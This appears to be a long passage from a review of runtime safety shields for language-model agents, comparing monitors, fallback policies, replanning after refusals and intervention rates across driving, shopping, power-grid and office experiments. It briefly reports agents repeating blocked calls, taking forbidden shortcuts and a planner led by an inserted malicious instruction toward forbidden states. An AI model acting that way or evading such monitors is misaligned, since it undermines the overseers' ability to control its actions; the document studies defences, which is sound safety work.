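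*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) filters text as a language model writes it, removing any next token whose safety value is below a threshold c. The paper proves that this can only improve the expected safety of the finished text. A token's value is the expected safety of the text if the original model keeps writing from there without the filter. ReGuard's value is instead based on the best possible recovery, so ReGuard permits riskier positions as long as a way out exists.

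#### Values from logs

Agents usually leave a log of every tool call and its result, and this log can replace a simulator. *SafetyDrift* (2026) fits a Markov chain to the safety-relevant facts in these logs and computes the chance that an agent will end in a violation. It finds that agents have points of no return, which depend on the type of task. Like ProbGuard, it predicts what the agent will probably do, so an agent that behaves differently would need a new estimate.

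Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, avoid this dependence. An engineer describes the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has permission to write files and whether it is in a protected folder. The logs show how often each type of tool call leads from one situation to another. The program then computes the highest probability of irreversible harm within a set number of steps, assuming that the agent always makes the most dangerous call the shield permits:

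risk with k steps left = max over permitted calls [ average risk with k − 1 steps left ]

ReGuard's value assumes that a good fallback policy will take over. Baheri and Wei assume the worst possible agent, so their bound holds for any language model behind the shield, including later ones. If the risk is too high, the program removes permitted calls one at a time, starting with those whose removal reduces risk the most for the least loss of useful work.

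The bound also allows for possible harm that does not appear in the logs. Suppose a call has two possible results, one harmful, and all 1,000 logged examples were harmless. With 50 combinations of situation and call to cover at 95 percent confidence, the bound still allows for a 6.2 percent probability that the next such call causes harm. With 100,000 harmless examples, this falls to 0.6 percent. These probabilities add up over a long task, so useful bounds need either large logs or calls with only one possible result.

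This caution kept the shield safe in a file-system test against a hazard that never appeared in the logs. A method that treated the logged frequencies as the true probabilities certified its shield as safe, but that shield then failed. Seven agents, six of them built on open language models, caused no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 runs. If the runs are independent and each has the same chance of an unsafe outcome, the true rate of unsafe outcomes is below about 0.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

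The method assumes that the agent can always stop safely and hand over to a person. That is reasonable for many file operations but false for the car in the driving test, which cannot stop.

#### Values from a language model's predictions

A third source of outcomes is a language model that predicts in words what an action will lead to. *SafePred* (2026) uses such a model for agents that operate a computer. It predicts short-term and long-term risks, compares them with a safety policy, and has the agent revise a risky action or its whole plan. It needs no training on real outcomes, but its predictions are only as good as the model's reasoning and the written policy. *DreamGuard* (2026) criticises such systems because they may need long reasoning before every action.

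In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether these predictions help. They ran four language models on office tasks and simulated household tasks, first without predictions and then with a gate that blocked actions whose predicted consequences were unsafe. By default, the same model made the predictions and chose the actions. The office score measures how well the agent followed safety rules, and the household score is the share of tasks it completed with confirmed safety.

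| Model | Office score, no predictions | Office score, with gate | Household, no predictions | Household, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

The gate improved safety for all four models on office tasks but for only one on household tasks. It also used about six times as many tokens per office task and three times as many per household task. When the agents could consult the predictions but did not have to follow them, the office score fell for two of the four models.

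The predictions were weak on dangerous steps. Because safe steps are common, a predictor can miss many dangerous ones and still be accurate overall. The forecasts also became less reliable for steps further ahead. When Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions, some of the safety gains remained. The agents may have become safer partly because the gate made them reconsider, regardless of the forecast.

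These results count against general language models as forecasters, but less against ReGuard. Pandya and colleagues trained their shield on simulated outcomes because they expected untrained judgements to be poor, and the failure of Myopic-Realistic fits this expectation. ReGuard also does not rely on the task policy to interpret a warning, because the sign of the safety value determines which action the car takes. It needs one pass through a small model per decision, so it avoids most of the extra computation. But Zhao and colleagues found that violations still occurred later in a task even after they had checked an individual action's predicted effect in a sandbox. A shield for office work would need to predict whether the agent can still continue safely after that action, and nobody has yet shown that a model can learn this for realistic software as ReGuard did for a track with two obstacles.

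## What should happen after the alarm

When a monitor rejects an action, the shield can stop the task, carry out a safe action of its own, or return the refusal to the task policy with a reason and let it plan again. Researchers disagree about which is best, partly because they test shields on tasks where the consequences of waiting are very different.

### What each response requires

Stopping requires the least from the developer, who needs a monitor but no fallback policy and does not have to know the right action. It suits tasks where nothing changes until the agent acts. If a shield blocks a file deletion, the file remains and a person can review the request later.

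Stopping works badly when events continue without the agent, as they do in a moving car. Shopping can have a deadline too. In Pandya and colleagues' shopping task, the agent can remove at most five items before checkout. One cart starts with seven items worth $469.89, and the budget is $50. If the agent stops, the cart reaches checkout over budget.

Substituting a safe action suits cars and robots because the replacement is ready before the next decision is due. But the shield needs enough information about the task to choose a replacement. Steering around an obstacle takes only geometry, whereas a shield that blocks a refund to the wrong customer would have to identify the right one.

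Replanning leaves that choice to the language model, which has the user's request and may find another way to fulfil it. *OSGuard* (2026), a set of tests for agents that operate a computer, includes a shield of this kind. The shield discards the blocked action and returns a brief reason, and the agent proposes another action from the same state. This works because the computer stays in that state while the agent replans, whereas a car at 10 m/s travels 10 metres for every second its model takes to replan.

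Some designs combine the responses. The shields in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) allow a limited number of retries, then block the call permanently and send a person the full history. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) separates responses that continue the task, such as retrying or restoring an earlier state, from those that halt it or hand it to a person. Under its approach, engineers write the rules for choosing between them before evaluating the system.

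### The ReGuard shielding experiment

Pandya and colleagues compared stopping with substitution in their driving simulator. Three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, took turns as the task policy. Each drove without a shield and with four different ones:

| Shield | What its monitor learned to predict | Response to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | Whether the next state is a failure | Ends the run |
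| LlamaGuard with Myopic-Realistic | Whether the next state is a failure | Steers as a language model's opinions taught it |
| LlamaGuard with Myopic-Privileged | Whether the next state is a failure | Steers as the privileged shield would |
| ReGuard | Whether the car can still avoid failure | Steers by its own safety values |

Because LlamaGuard has no training in driving, the researchers trained an equivalent monitor on 200,000 examples from runs of the smallest Llama model. This monitor started from the same 1-billion-parameter model as ReGuard, so a difference in model size cannot explain the results.

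ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three task policies.

The stopping shield had the lowest failure rate but didn't raise the success rate, because the researchers counted a halted run as neither a failure nor a success. Suppose an unshielded model reaches the goal in 30 of 100 runs and crashes in the other 70. A monitor that ends every run just before a crash would lower the failure rate from 70 percent to zero but leave the success rate at 30 percent, because the halted cars never reach the goal. A false alarm would lower the success rate by ending a run that would have succeeded.

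### Why a good fallback policy did not help

Adding a fallback policy to the LlamaGuard monitor barely improved the success rate, even when the fallback was Myopic-Privileged, which succeeded in 81.9 percent of runs when it chose every action. Pandya and colleagues explain that the monitor switched to the fallback too late.

The size of the car's turning circle shows why. Suppose the car is heading for the middle of an obstacle with a radius of 10 metres. With a turning radius of 12 metres, it has to start turning at least 8.4 metres before the edge, because √(22² − 12²) − 10 ≈ 8.4. Each decision to go straight uses up 5 metres:

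| Distance to the obstacle | One-step monitor's verdict on "straight" | Can the car still turn away? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | Accepts, because 7 m would remain | Yes |
| 7 m | Accepts, because 2 m would remain | No |
| 2 m | Rejects | No |

A predictive monitor would reject "straight" at 12 metres, while the fallback policy could still turn the car.

The equation Pandya and colleagues give for the car's motion suggests an even bigger problem. In each step, the car moves along its current heading, and the chosen letter changes only the heading for the next step. If the simulator follows this equation exactly, steering left, right or straight leads to the same position half a second later. The one-step labels would then be identical for all three letters, and a monitor that learned them perfectly would raise the alarm only when no fallback policy could prevent a crash.

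ReGuard's monitor still accepts many dangerous actions, but because it learned from longer-term consequences, it raises some alarms early enough for the car to recover.

### A shield that can only give advice

A shield cannot replace an action when a person makes the final decision. Pandya and colleagues tested this case using the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to simulate a driver. ReGuard, retrained to write full sentences, advised the driver whenever its monitor flagged the driver's intended action as unsafe.

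One version of the driver had no special instructions. The other followed advice only if it sounded very urgent and otherwise chose a direction other than the one recommended. In a separate test, the adviser spoke at every step, and the researchers compared ReGuard with the untrained 1-billion-parameter model.

| Driver | Adviser | When it gave advice | Success rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
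| Ordinary | None | – | 44.9% | 54.7% |
| Ordinary | ReGuard | After an alarm (62.1% of steps) | 64.2% | 25.4% |
| Ordinary | Untrained Llama | Every step | 82.4% | 16.6% |
| Ordinary | ReGuard | Every step | 84.9% | 15.1% |
| Needs urgency | None | – | 26.4% | 67.8% |
| Needs urgency | ReGuard | After an alarm (72.4% of steps) | 41.6% | 57.1% |
| Needs urgency | Untrained Llama | Every step | 42.9% | 56.7% |
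| Needs urgency | ReGuard | Every step | 53.3% | 46.5% |

Advice after an alarm helped both drivers. With the ordinary driver, however, about 10 percent of advised runs ended in neither success nor failure, compared with 0.4 percent of unadvised runs, so some of the avoided crashes did not become successful trips.

The researchers put the correct steering direction from the privileged shield into the adviser's prompt. The test therefore measures whether the adviser can persuade the driver and speak at the right time, but not whether it can work out what the driver should do. The untrained model's 82.4 percent suggests that most of the benefit for the ordinary driver came from giving the adviser the correct direction. Safety training added only 2.5 percentage points with that driver, but 10.4 points with the driver who needed urgency.

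ReGuard adapted its wording to that driver, for instance by mentioning danger and writing the direction in capitals. But it did not have to infer that the driver would respond only to urgency, because this was in its prompt. A real driver may also react quite differently from a language model given a two-sentence personality description.

### Returning a reason to the model

*SafeTap* provides the best evidence for explaining an intervention to the task policy. Its shield replaces the unsafe action immediately and does not depend on the model's response. The planning model receives an explanation that it can take into account in its next command.

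Rodríguez and Sánchez counted repeated unsafe proposals in episodes of 10,000 steps. Explanations reduced the average count across the four robots from 42 to 17, or by about 59 percent. The reduction ranged from 57 percent for the heavy-load model to 62 percent for the indoor one. The planner still made unsafe proposals, so the explanations could not have replaced the shield.

In the main test, explanations cut the unshielded planner's violations from 560 to 356, compared with 495 with human commands. The paper does not say how a planner without a shield could receive explanations of corrections. Perhaps the shield ran in the background without changing the robot's actions.

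An explanation matters more when the shield does not provide a replacement action. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested refusals with and without a reason on five language models that call software tools. Without a reason, agents often repeated the blocked call. Giving reasons reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. Agents also later met the missing requirement, such as getting the user's confirmation, for 9.1 percent of refused actions, up from 5.5 percent. Task success rose only from 68.9 to 70.9 percent, which could easily be chance.

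Kekatos and colleagues found a much higher recovery rate in their medical evacuation simulator. They ran 400 missions with a planner scripted to deliver a patient's record to the fastest available facility, but its script did not include the rules about sharing the record. If the shield refused because of the destination, the planner tried the next facility, and if an authorisation was missing, it requested it and tried again.

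| | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Missions that broke a rule | 77% | 0% |
| Missions that delivered the record | 100% | 85% |

The shield refused at least one call in 308 missions, and 248 of these, about four in five, still ended in a permitted delivery. In the other 60, no permitted facility was available. The planner therefore recovered in every mission where a permitted facility was available, and the four-in-five figure mainly reflects how often the researchers' scenarios contained one. The refusals added a median of only two tool calls and one round of planning.

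This planner was written to respond correctly to each kind of refusal, but a language model might not. The researchers ran a small trial with the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, using 12 missions in each of four conditions. When they inserted a malicious instruction, the model reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 missions without the shield and in none with it. On harmless missions, it reached one once without the shield and never with it.

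But the shield refused an average of 4.6 calls per harmless mission, compared with 2.4 per mission with the malicious instruction. The model has to plan again after each refusal, so the shield added more planning to harmless missions. The results don't include a completion rate, so we can't tell whether the model usually found a permitted way to finish. Twelve missions per condition are also too few to estimate the violation rate precisely.

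Replanning had one clear safety advantage in both tests. A refused call leaves the mission unchanged, so the agent can try again from the same position.

### Recoveries that take several steps

A pass-or-fail test can block the replanning it is supposed to encourage. For example, removing the most expensive item, at $209.99, from the $469.89 shopping cart leaves $259.90. A shield that accepts an action only if the resulting total is under $50 would reject this removal and every other first step, so the cart would stay as it was.

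Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SiLR*, studied this problem on simulated power grids that start with overloaded lines. Their shield applies each proposal to a copy of the grid and gives one of three verdicts:

- *Pass*: no line remains overloaded.
- *Safe progress*: some lines remain overloaded, but no new line becomes overloaded and no existing overload gets noticeably worse.
- *Fail*: anything else.

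The shield carries out actions with either of the first two verdicts. After a failure, the language model proposes another action from the same state.

The example below shows the problem with a simpler way to measure progress, which is to add up the overloads and accept any action that lowers the total. The second proposal comes from the paper, and the other two are invented.

| | Line A | Line B | Line C | Total | Pass-or-fail test | Test of the total | SiLR |
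|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | – | – | – |
| First proposal | 4 | 10 | 0 | 14 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Second proposal | 19 | 0.1 | 0 | 19.1 | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Third proposal | 6 | 6 | 3 | 15 | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

The second proposal lowers the total but nearly doubles the overload on line A. The third spreads the overload to another line. Zhou and colleagues prove that no single score can avoid all such mistakes, because it has to rank states that are better in one respect and worse in another.

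In the main experiment, Qwen3-14B had eight steps to clear the overloads, with up to three proposals per step. The researchers first ran three selected scenarios seven times each, then a full set of 24 scenarios five times each.

| Rule for accepting an action | Recoveries, three scenarios | Recoveries, all 24 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 1 of 21 | – |
| Pass-or-fail test | 0 of 21 | 0 of 120 |
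| Best test of the total | 9 of 21 | 96 of 120 |
| No newly overloaded lines | 20 of 21 | 113 of 120 |
| Full SiLR rule | 21 of 21 | 120 of 120 |

The zeros for the pass-or-fail test were inevitable because the researchers selected three scenarios that no single action could solve. They had generated 600 scenarios, and one action was enough in 153 of the rest. The comparison with the total is more informative, and the full set is a fairer basis for it than the three selected scenarios. Even with the imperfect score, the grid recovered in 80 percent of those runs.

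For recovery, checking only for newly overloaded lines worked almost as well as the full rule, which also checks each line's severity. The severity check mainly improves safety. When the researchers added voltage limits to the line limits and tested 42,410 unsafe actions, the simpler rule accepted 63.2 percent of them and the full rule accepted none.

Graded admission still depends on the language model to find actions that lead to recovery. In a second simulator, which manages batteries in buildings, Gemma 3 recovered in only 10 of 15 runs. In one scenario the shield accepted everything the model proposed, but the model stalled before the final step. The shield also counts an action that changes nothing as safe progress, so a model could have its actions accepted forever without fixing the grid.

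The rule also lets each existing overload grow by about 5 percent per step, because the controls are coarse. Over eight steps, an overload could grow by nearly 50 percent. Graded admission therefore suits only failures that remain reversible, such as an overload that a power line can often tolerate for a while. It does not suit car collisions, which cannot be undone.

### A test that would settle the matter

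Each existing experiment covers only part of the comparison. Pandya and colleagues tested the late monitor with stopping and with two fallback policies, but tested ReGuard's earlier monitor only with ReGuard's own fallback policy. In its household test, *ProbGuard* paired one monitor with stopping and with a warning to the model, but not with substitution.

A decisive experiment would test the same monitor with each of the three responses, using the same simulator, task policies and starting positions. The driving simulator could be used if the car had brakes, so that stopping took distance instead of ending the run, and if the car kept moving while the language model replanned.

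The monitor should use the car's exact state. ReGuard's monitor learned what its own fallback policy could do, so using it would bias the comparison toward substitution. The researchers could then vary how early the alarm came and count successes, failures and unfinished runs. If the model took one second to replan, replanning should need about 10 metres more warning than substitution.

Researchers should repeat the comparison between substitution and replanning in simulated office work, where a refused call leaves everything unchanged. If substitution worked better in driving and replanning worked better in the office, developers could choose a response based on whether the situation gets worse while the model replans. If substitution worked better in both, they would have a reason to build fallback policies for software agents too, despite the extra work.

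## Whether larger and more capable models need less correction

Every intervention by a shield can delay or disrupt a task, so the frequency of interventions matters. One view is that shields will need to intervene less as language models improve, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and so gives the monitor fewer unsafe proposals to reject.

Sceptics doubt that larger and more capable models need less correction, because a model can be good at language without being good at judging speeds and distances. A model that pursues its goal harder may also propose more forbidden actions, if those are the quickest way to reach it. This may be why the planning model in *SafeTap* caused more violations than human commands did.

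Both sides could be right, because they are considering different mistakes. More capable models may misjudge a gap less often but take forbidden shortcuts more often. The number of interventions depends on which mistake is more common in the task.

### What the intervention rate measures

Suppose that a task policy proposes an unsafe action on a share p of its time steps. The monitor detects a share D of the unsafe proposals and raises a false alarm on a share F of the safe ones. Then:

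intervention rate = p × D + (1 − p) × F

The table compares a policy that is unsafe on 30 percent of steps with one that is unsafe on 5 percent. The monitor detects 90 percent of unsafe proposals in every row.

| Unsafe proposals | False-alarm rate | Intervention rate | Interventions that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.05 | 30.5% | 11% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 9.25% | 51% |
| 30% | 0.2 | 41% | 34% |
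| 5% | 0.2 | 23.5% | 81% |

The better policy makes one-sixth as many unsafe proposals, but the intervention rate falls less, by about 70 percent with the more accurate monitor and 43 percent with the other. Even a policy that never made an unsafe proposal would trigger interventions on 5 or 20 percent of steps, depending on the monitor, because of false alarms.

As models improve, false alarms make up a larger share of interventions, so reducing them becomes more important. The better policy is still safer. With a monitor that misses one unsafe proposal in ten, it takes unsafe actions on 0.5 percent of steps, compared with 3 percent for the weaker policy.

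A developer who knows the monitor's error rates can also work backwards from the intervention rate to the policy:

p = (intervention rate − F) / (D − F)

With D = 0.9 and F = 0.05, an intervention rate of 20 percent means that about 18 percent of the proposals were unsafe.

The calculation fails when D and F are close, because the monitor then flags safe and unsafe proposals about equally often. This was true of several general language models that Pandya and colleagues prompted to judge driving actions. The last two columns below show the formula's results for their measured error rates.

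| Monitor | Detects unsafe actions | False alarms | Rate if 30% of proposals are unsafe | Rate if 5% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReGuard | 56% | 1% | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 58% | 48% | 51.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% | 75% | 74.7% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5% | 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 92% | 98% | 96.2% | 97.7% |

The intervention rate would be 5 percent for both policies with Llama-3.1-70B as the monitor, and slightly higher for the safer policy with GPT-5 as the monitor. The task policy may therefore have improved even if the intervention rate stays flat.

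These are only illustrations, because the researchers measured each monitor's errors in runs that the same model controlled. The error rates could change if another model controlled the runs.

### Why equally skilled policies can differ

The intervention rate also depends on where a policy takes the car. Suppose two equally skilled drivers each propose an unsafe action on 2 percent of steps on open road and 40 percent of steps near an obstacle. One takes a wide route and spends 10 percent of its steps near obstacles, while the other takes a shorter route and spends 40 percent there.

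| Route | Steps near obstacles | Unsafe proposals | Intervention rate (D = 0.9, F = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 10% | 5.8% | 9.9% |
| Short | 40% | 17.2% | 19.6% |

The shield intervenes twice as often against the driver on the short route. A more capable model might well choose that route because it is faster.

How the shield responds to an unsafe action also affects how often it intervenes. If it steers the car into open space, the model's next few proposals are likely to be safe. If it only blocks the action, the situation stays the same and the model may propose the same action again, so one mistake can count as several interventions.

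### One shield for three task policies

The driving experiment by Pandya and colleagues kept the shield the same and varied the size of the task policy, using Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three.

Pandya and colleagues present each model's success, failure and intervention rates in a bar chart but draw no conclusion about whether the larger models needed fewer interventions.

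In the experiment, ReGuard improved the driving of a model eight times its size, so a shield can be much smaller than the model it corrects.

The comparison between shields may be less fair for the larger models, because the one-step monitor learned from the smallest model's driving and a larger model may take the car to positions that were rare in those examples. ReGuard learned from its own driving, so its training depended less on any one task policy. A monitor trained on one model's runs could become less accurate when a developer replaces that model with a better one.

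#### The same model with different prompts

In the simulated driving test, ReGuard advised the same 8-billion-parameter model under two prompts, one for an ordinary driver and one for a driver who needed urgency. ReGuard intervened on 62.1 percent of steps with the ordinary driver and 72.4 percent with the other, a difference that model size cannot explain.

These rates are also higher than ReGuard could have produced with its error rates from the earlier driving test. With a detection rate of 56 percent, even a driver who proposed an unsafe action at every step would have triggered the alarm on only 56 percent of steps. But a detection rate from one test cannot be assumed to hold in another. The researchers had retrained ReGuard to give advice in sentences and set its alarm at a small threshold, and the driver may also have taken the car to different positions.

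Changing the prompt had a larger effect in the highway experiment by Atsuta and colleagues. When they removed the instruction to keep a safe distance, the share of GPT-4o's lane changes that the controller had to correct rose from 7 to 33 percent.

A developer who switches to a larger model and rewrites the prompt at the same time cannot tell whether the model caused a drop in the intervention rate.

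### General models in the driving test

In another part of their study, Pandya and colleagues had five general models drive the simulated car without any training for the task. They prompted each model to act as a shield, and the car followed the model's own choice of direction at every step. ReGuard is included for comparison.

| Model | Success rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
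| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |
| ReGuard (1 billion parameters, trained) | 77.3% | 18.8% |

OpenAI's three models rank as expected from their general ability, which fits the view that better models need less correction. But the best of them still failed in about six of ten runs. ReGuard succeeded almost twice as often as GPT-5, so training on this task helped far more than size or general ability.

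Developers have since replaced all five general models with stronger ones, so the results are a poor guide to how a current model would drive. GPT-5 also ran at its minimal thinking setting and might have done better with more time to reason. But a model driving a real car would have little time to reason, because the task requires a decision every half second.

It is also unclear how much skill a success rate of 22 percent reflects. Pandya and colleagues report no result for a driver that picks letters at random, and some starting positions may be easy enough for almost any choice to work.

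Model size alone predicted little. In the adviser test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded in 44.9 percent of runs when driving without advice, about twice the rate of the 70-billion-parameter model in the table. The two tests used somewhat different prompts and may have used different starting positions, so this difference does not show that the smaller model drives better.

The effect of the prompt makes such comparisons even less certain. The 8-billion-parameter driver succeeded in 26.4 percent of runs when it drove alone with instructions to follow only urgent advice. Those instructions lowered its success rate by 18.5 percentage points, although no adviser was present. That drop is larger than the 17.2-point gap between the best and worst general models in the table.

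When judging individual actions, GPT-4o rejected every recoverable action and accepted 99 percent of the unrecoverable ones. Random guessing would have been right far more often. If GPT-4o had known nothing about driving, its answers should have been unrelated to the outcome, so a result this consistently wrong may point to a problem with the question or the scoring.

### The shopping test

In the shopping task, where the cart has to be under $50 at checkout, general models did much better. Pandya and colleagues tried eight starting carts:

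| Model | Carts under budget | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 of 8 | 62.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 of 8 | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 7 of 8 | 87.5% |
| ReGuard | 7 of 8 | 87.5% |

The three Llama models show no improvement with size, but with only eight carts per model, one different outcome would shift a success rate by 12.5 percentage points and could change their order. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 24 to 91 percent for five successes in eight and about 47 to nearly 100 percent for seven in eight, so even GPT-4o's lead could be chance. All four models are also out of date.

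One run shows the kind of mistake that a stronger model would have to avoid. The cart held seven items, priced at $209.99, $101.99, $68.50, $34.00, $23.95, $16.99 and $14.47. The agent could remove five, so it had to keep two that together cost no more than $50. Llama-3.1-8B removed items in this order:

| Removal | Item removed | Cart total | Cheapest possible total at checkout |
|---|---|---|---|
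| 1 | $68.50 | $401.39 | $31.46 |
| 2 | $23.95 | $377.44 | $31.46 |
| 3 | $14.47 | $362.97 | $50.99 |
| 4 | $34.00 | $328.97 | $118.98 |
| 5 | $209.99 | $118.98 | $118.98 |

The third removal lowered the total but made failure unavoidable, because the two cheapest remaining items together cost 99 cents more than the budget. A predictive shield would have accepted the first two removals and rejected the third.

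GPT-4o removed five items, starting with the most expensive and working down, which left $40.94 in the cart. ReGuard removed the same five items in a different order.

Pandya and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o did well at shopping because the public web data it was trained on covers such tasks thoroughly, so it could learn a nearly optimal recovery policy without further training. This would explain why it equalled ReGuard at shopping but had less than half ReGuard's success rate at driving. If they are right, whether a new model needs less correction depends on how familiar it is with the task, and developers cannot infer this from its general ability. However, the tests covered only eight shopping carts and one driving track, which is too little evidence to confirm the explanation.

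### Small models on a simulated highway

*Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, the 2025 study in which Gemma 3 avoided most collisions by driving slowly, also tested Alibaba's Qwen3. The versions had 12 and 14 billion parameters, and neither had a shield. The study compared them with a driver trained by reinforcement learning, using a small neural network of roughly 70,000 parameters. The results come from 100 runs on each of three simulated roads:

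| Road | Driver | Runs without a collision | Speed score | Lane changes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Qwen3-14B | 87% | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Highway | Gemma3-12B | 91% | 0.07 | 0 |
| Highway | Trained network | 89% | 0.68 | 4.47 |
| Highway, lighter simulation | Qwen3-14B | 72% | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Highway, lighter simulation | Gemma3-12B | 94% | 0.05 | 0 |
| Highway, lighter simulation | Trained network | 79% | 0.64 | 3.61 |
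| Merging traffic | Qwen3-14B | 31% | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| Merging traffic | Gemma3-12B | 75% | 0.14 | 0 |
| Merging traffic | Trained network | 73% | 0.74 | 1.07 |

A speed score of 0 means an average of 20 m/s or less, and a score of 1 means 30 m/s or more. Gemma therefore averaged between about 20.5 and 21.4 m/s, although its prompt set a target of around 30 m/s when that was safe.

The two language models are almost the same size, differing by two billion parameters, but their success rates in merging traffic are 44 percentage points apart. How cautiously each one drove probably explains more of this gap than its size does. Qwen's success rate was lowest when it drove fastest.

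The trained network's results support the argument that language skill does not give a model physical judgement. In merging traffic, the network drove faster than Qwen and avoided a collision more than twice as often, with a tiny fraction of the parameters. Gemma avoided collisions about as often as the network, but only by driving much more slowly.

Neither language model reliably followed the prompt's driving advice. In one test situation, a collision was one second away in the current and left lanes but four seconds away in the right lane. The prompt told the models to prefer the safest lane in such a case, but both chose to slow down in their current lane.

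A shield would probably correct Gemma less often than Qwen, at least in merging traffic, but fewer corrections would not mean that Gemma is the more capable driver. A better driver that used gaps in traffic to keep up its speed would face more situations where a wrong choice causes a collision, so it could trigger more interventions than Gemma while being more useful.

### The size of the shield's own model

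Developers can also use a larger model as the shield's monitor. This changes the monitor's error rates but not the task policy. In the earlier example, reducing the monitor's false-alarm rate from 0.2 to 0.05 lowers the better policy's intervention rate from 23.5 to 9.25 percent, although the policy still makes the same number of unsafe proposals.

In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the same language model chose the actions and predicted their consequences by default. A stronger model might therefore have proposed fewer unsafe actions, recognised more of them, or both. Experiments that change the model in both roles at once cannot separate these effects.

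*GuardReasoner* (2025) gives a cleaner comparison for monitors that classify text. Its guard models write out their reasoning before they judge whether a prompt or an answer is harmful and whether a chatbot has refused a request. The table gives their scores out of 100, alongside those of an older guard model from Meta.

| Guard model | Harmful prompts | Harmful answers | Refusals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
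| GuardReasoner, 1 billion parameters | 77.68 | 79.06 | 88.51 | 81.75 |
| GuardReasoner, 3 billion | 80.76 | 80.80 | 85.95 | 82.50 |
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion | 81.09 | 81.22 | 89.96 | 84.09 |
| LLaMA Guard 3, 8 billion | 68.47 | 64.97 | 56.32 | 63.25 |

GuardReasoner's training mattered much more than its size. Making the model eight times larger raised its average score by only 2.3 points. Its smallest version scored 18.5 points higher than LLaMA Guard 3, which has eight times as many parameters.

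A large guard model can also do badly on unfamiliar inputs. Young (2025) tested ten guard models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The most accurate one, with 8 billion parameters, fell from 91.0 percent accuracy on public test prompts to 33.8 percent on new ones, while a 5-billion-parameter model lost only 6.5 percentage points.

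Both studies tested judgements about text, so they do not show how much a larger monitor would help in a moving car. A larger version of ReGuard's monitor might accept fewer dangerous actions, but the shielding experiment did not test this, because it compared three sizes of the task policy, not of the monitor.

### Testing one shield with many models

Little direct evidence supports the claim that better models need less correction. ReGuard's experiment covers three old models from one family on a single track. Two experiments from 2026 also put shields around several models, but their main results concern measures other than the amount of correction. In *MENTOR*, small open models gained the most task success, which is consistent with stronger models needing less help. Baheri and Wei found no unsafe outcomes with any of seven agents, which supports the shield but does not show how much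 it corrected each one.

A better experiment would use several sizes of model from one family and several generations from one developer, including current models. The shield would stay the same throughout, and its monitor should use the exact state of the simulated world to keep its errors small. The researchers could then take three measurements:

1. *Unsafe proposals in the same situations.* Each model proposes an action in every one of a fixed set of saved states. The researchers try each action on a copy of the simulator and check whether the best available fallback policy could still avoid failure. This removes the effect of different routes.
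2. *Interventions in closed loop.* Each model then drives with the shield on. The researchers record interventions, false alarms, successes, failures and speed. If two models make equally many unsafe proposals in the saved states but differ in closed loop, the likely reason is that they take the car to different places.
3. *The effect of the prompt.* The researchers repeat both tests with a neutral prompt, one that stresses safety and one that stresses finishing quickly.

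About 435 independent saved states per model would be enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between unsafe shares of 10 and 5 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. The states should come from many different runs, because successive moments of one run are too similar to count as independent.

The driving task alone could not test whether more determined models take more forbidden shortcuts, because the car moves at constant speed and a crash never helps it reach the goal. The medical evacuation simulator of Kekatos and colleagues would be a better test, because the fastest facility is sometimes not allowed to receive the patient's record. If stronger models made fewer unsafe proposals in the driving task but chose the forbidden facility more often when the prompt stressed speed, developers could expect them to need fewer corrections for poor judgement and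 more for breaking rules.

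## What a claim of safety depends on

Rodríguez and Sánchez claim that their shielded robot meets its specification regardless of the language model's commands. Pandya and colleagues claim that a learned shield, trained on simulated outcomes, can cover situations for which nobody wrote a rule. Critics can object that both claims hold only inside the simulator and only for the harm that the specification describes.

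A claim that a shield makes an agent safe depends on four conditions. The specification must capture the harm, the shield must have a correct view of the situation, the simulator must match the world, and every consequential action must pass through the shield. Researchers on both sides largely agree that a proof about a shield rests on assumptions and that a success rate in a simulator describes performance in that simulator. They disagree about how much the conditions matter in practice.

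### Whether the specification captures the harm

An engineer can get a rule from several sources, and each source tends to produce a different kind of error. The table compares four rules meant to prevent a car that brakes at 5 m/s² from hitting a stationary vehicle. The first and last come from the AgentSpec tests by Wang and colleagues, and the other two are illustrative.

| Source of the rule | Rule | Where it fails |
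|---|---|---|
| Distance set by hand | Keep 10 metres from the vehicle ahead | Above 10 m/s, because the car needs more room to stop |
| Temporal-logic formula | Always keep a gap of at least v² / (2 × 5) | On snow, where the car cannot brake at 5 m/s² |
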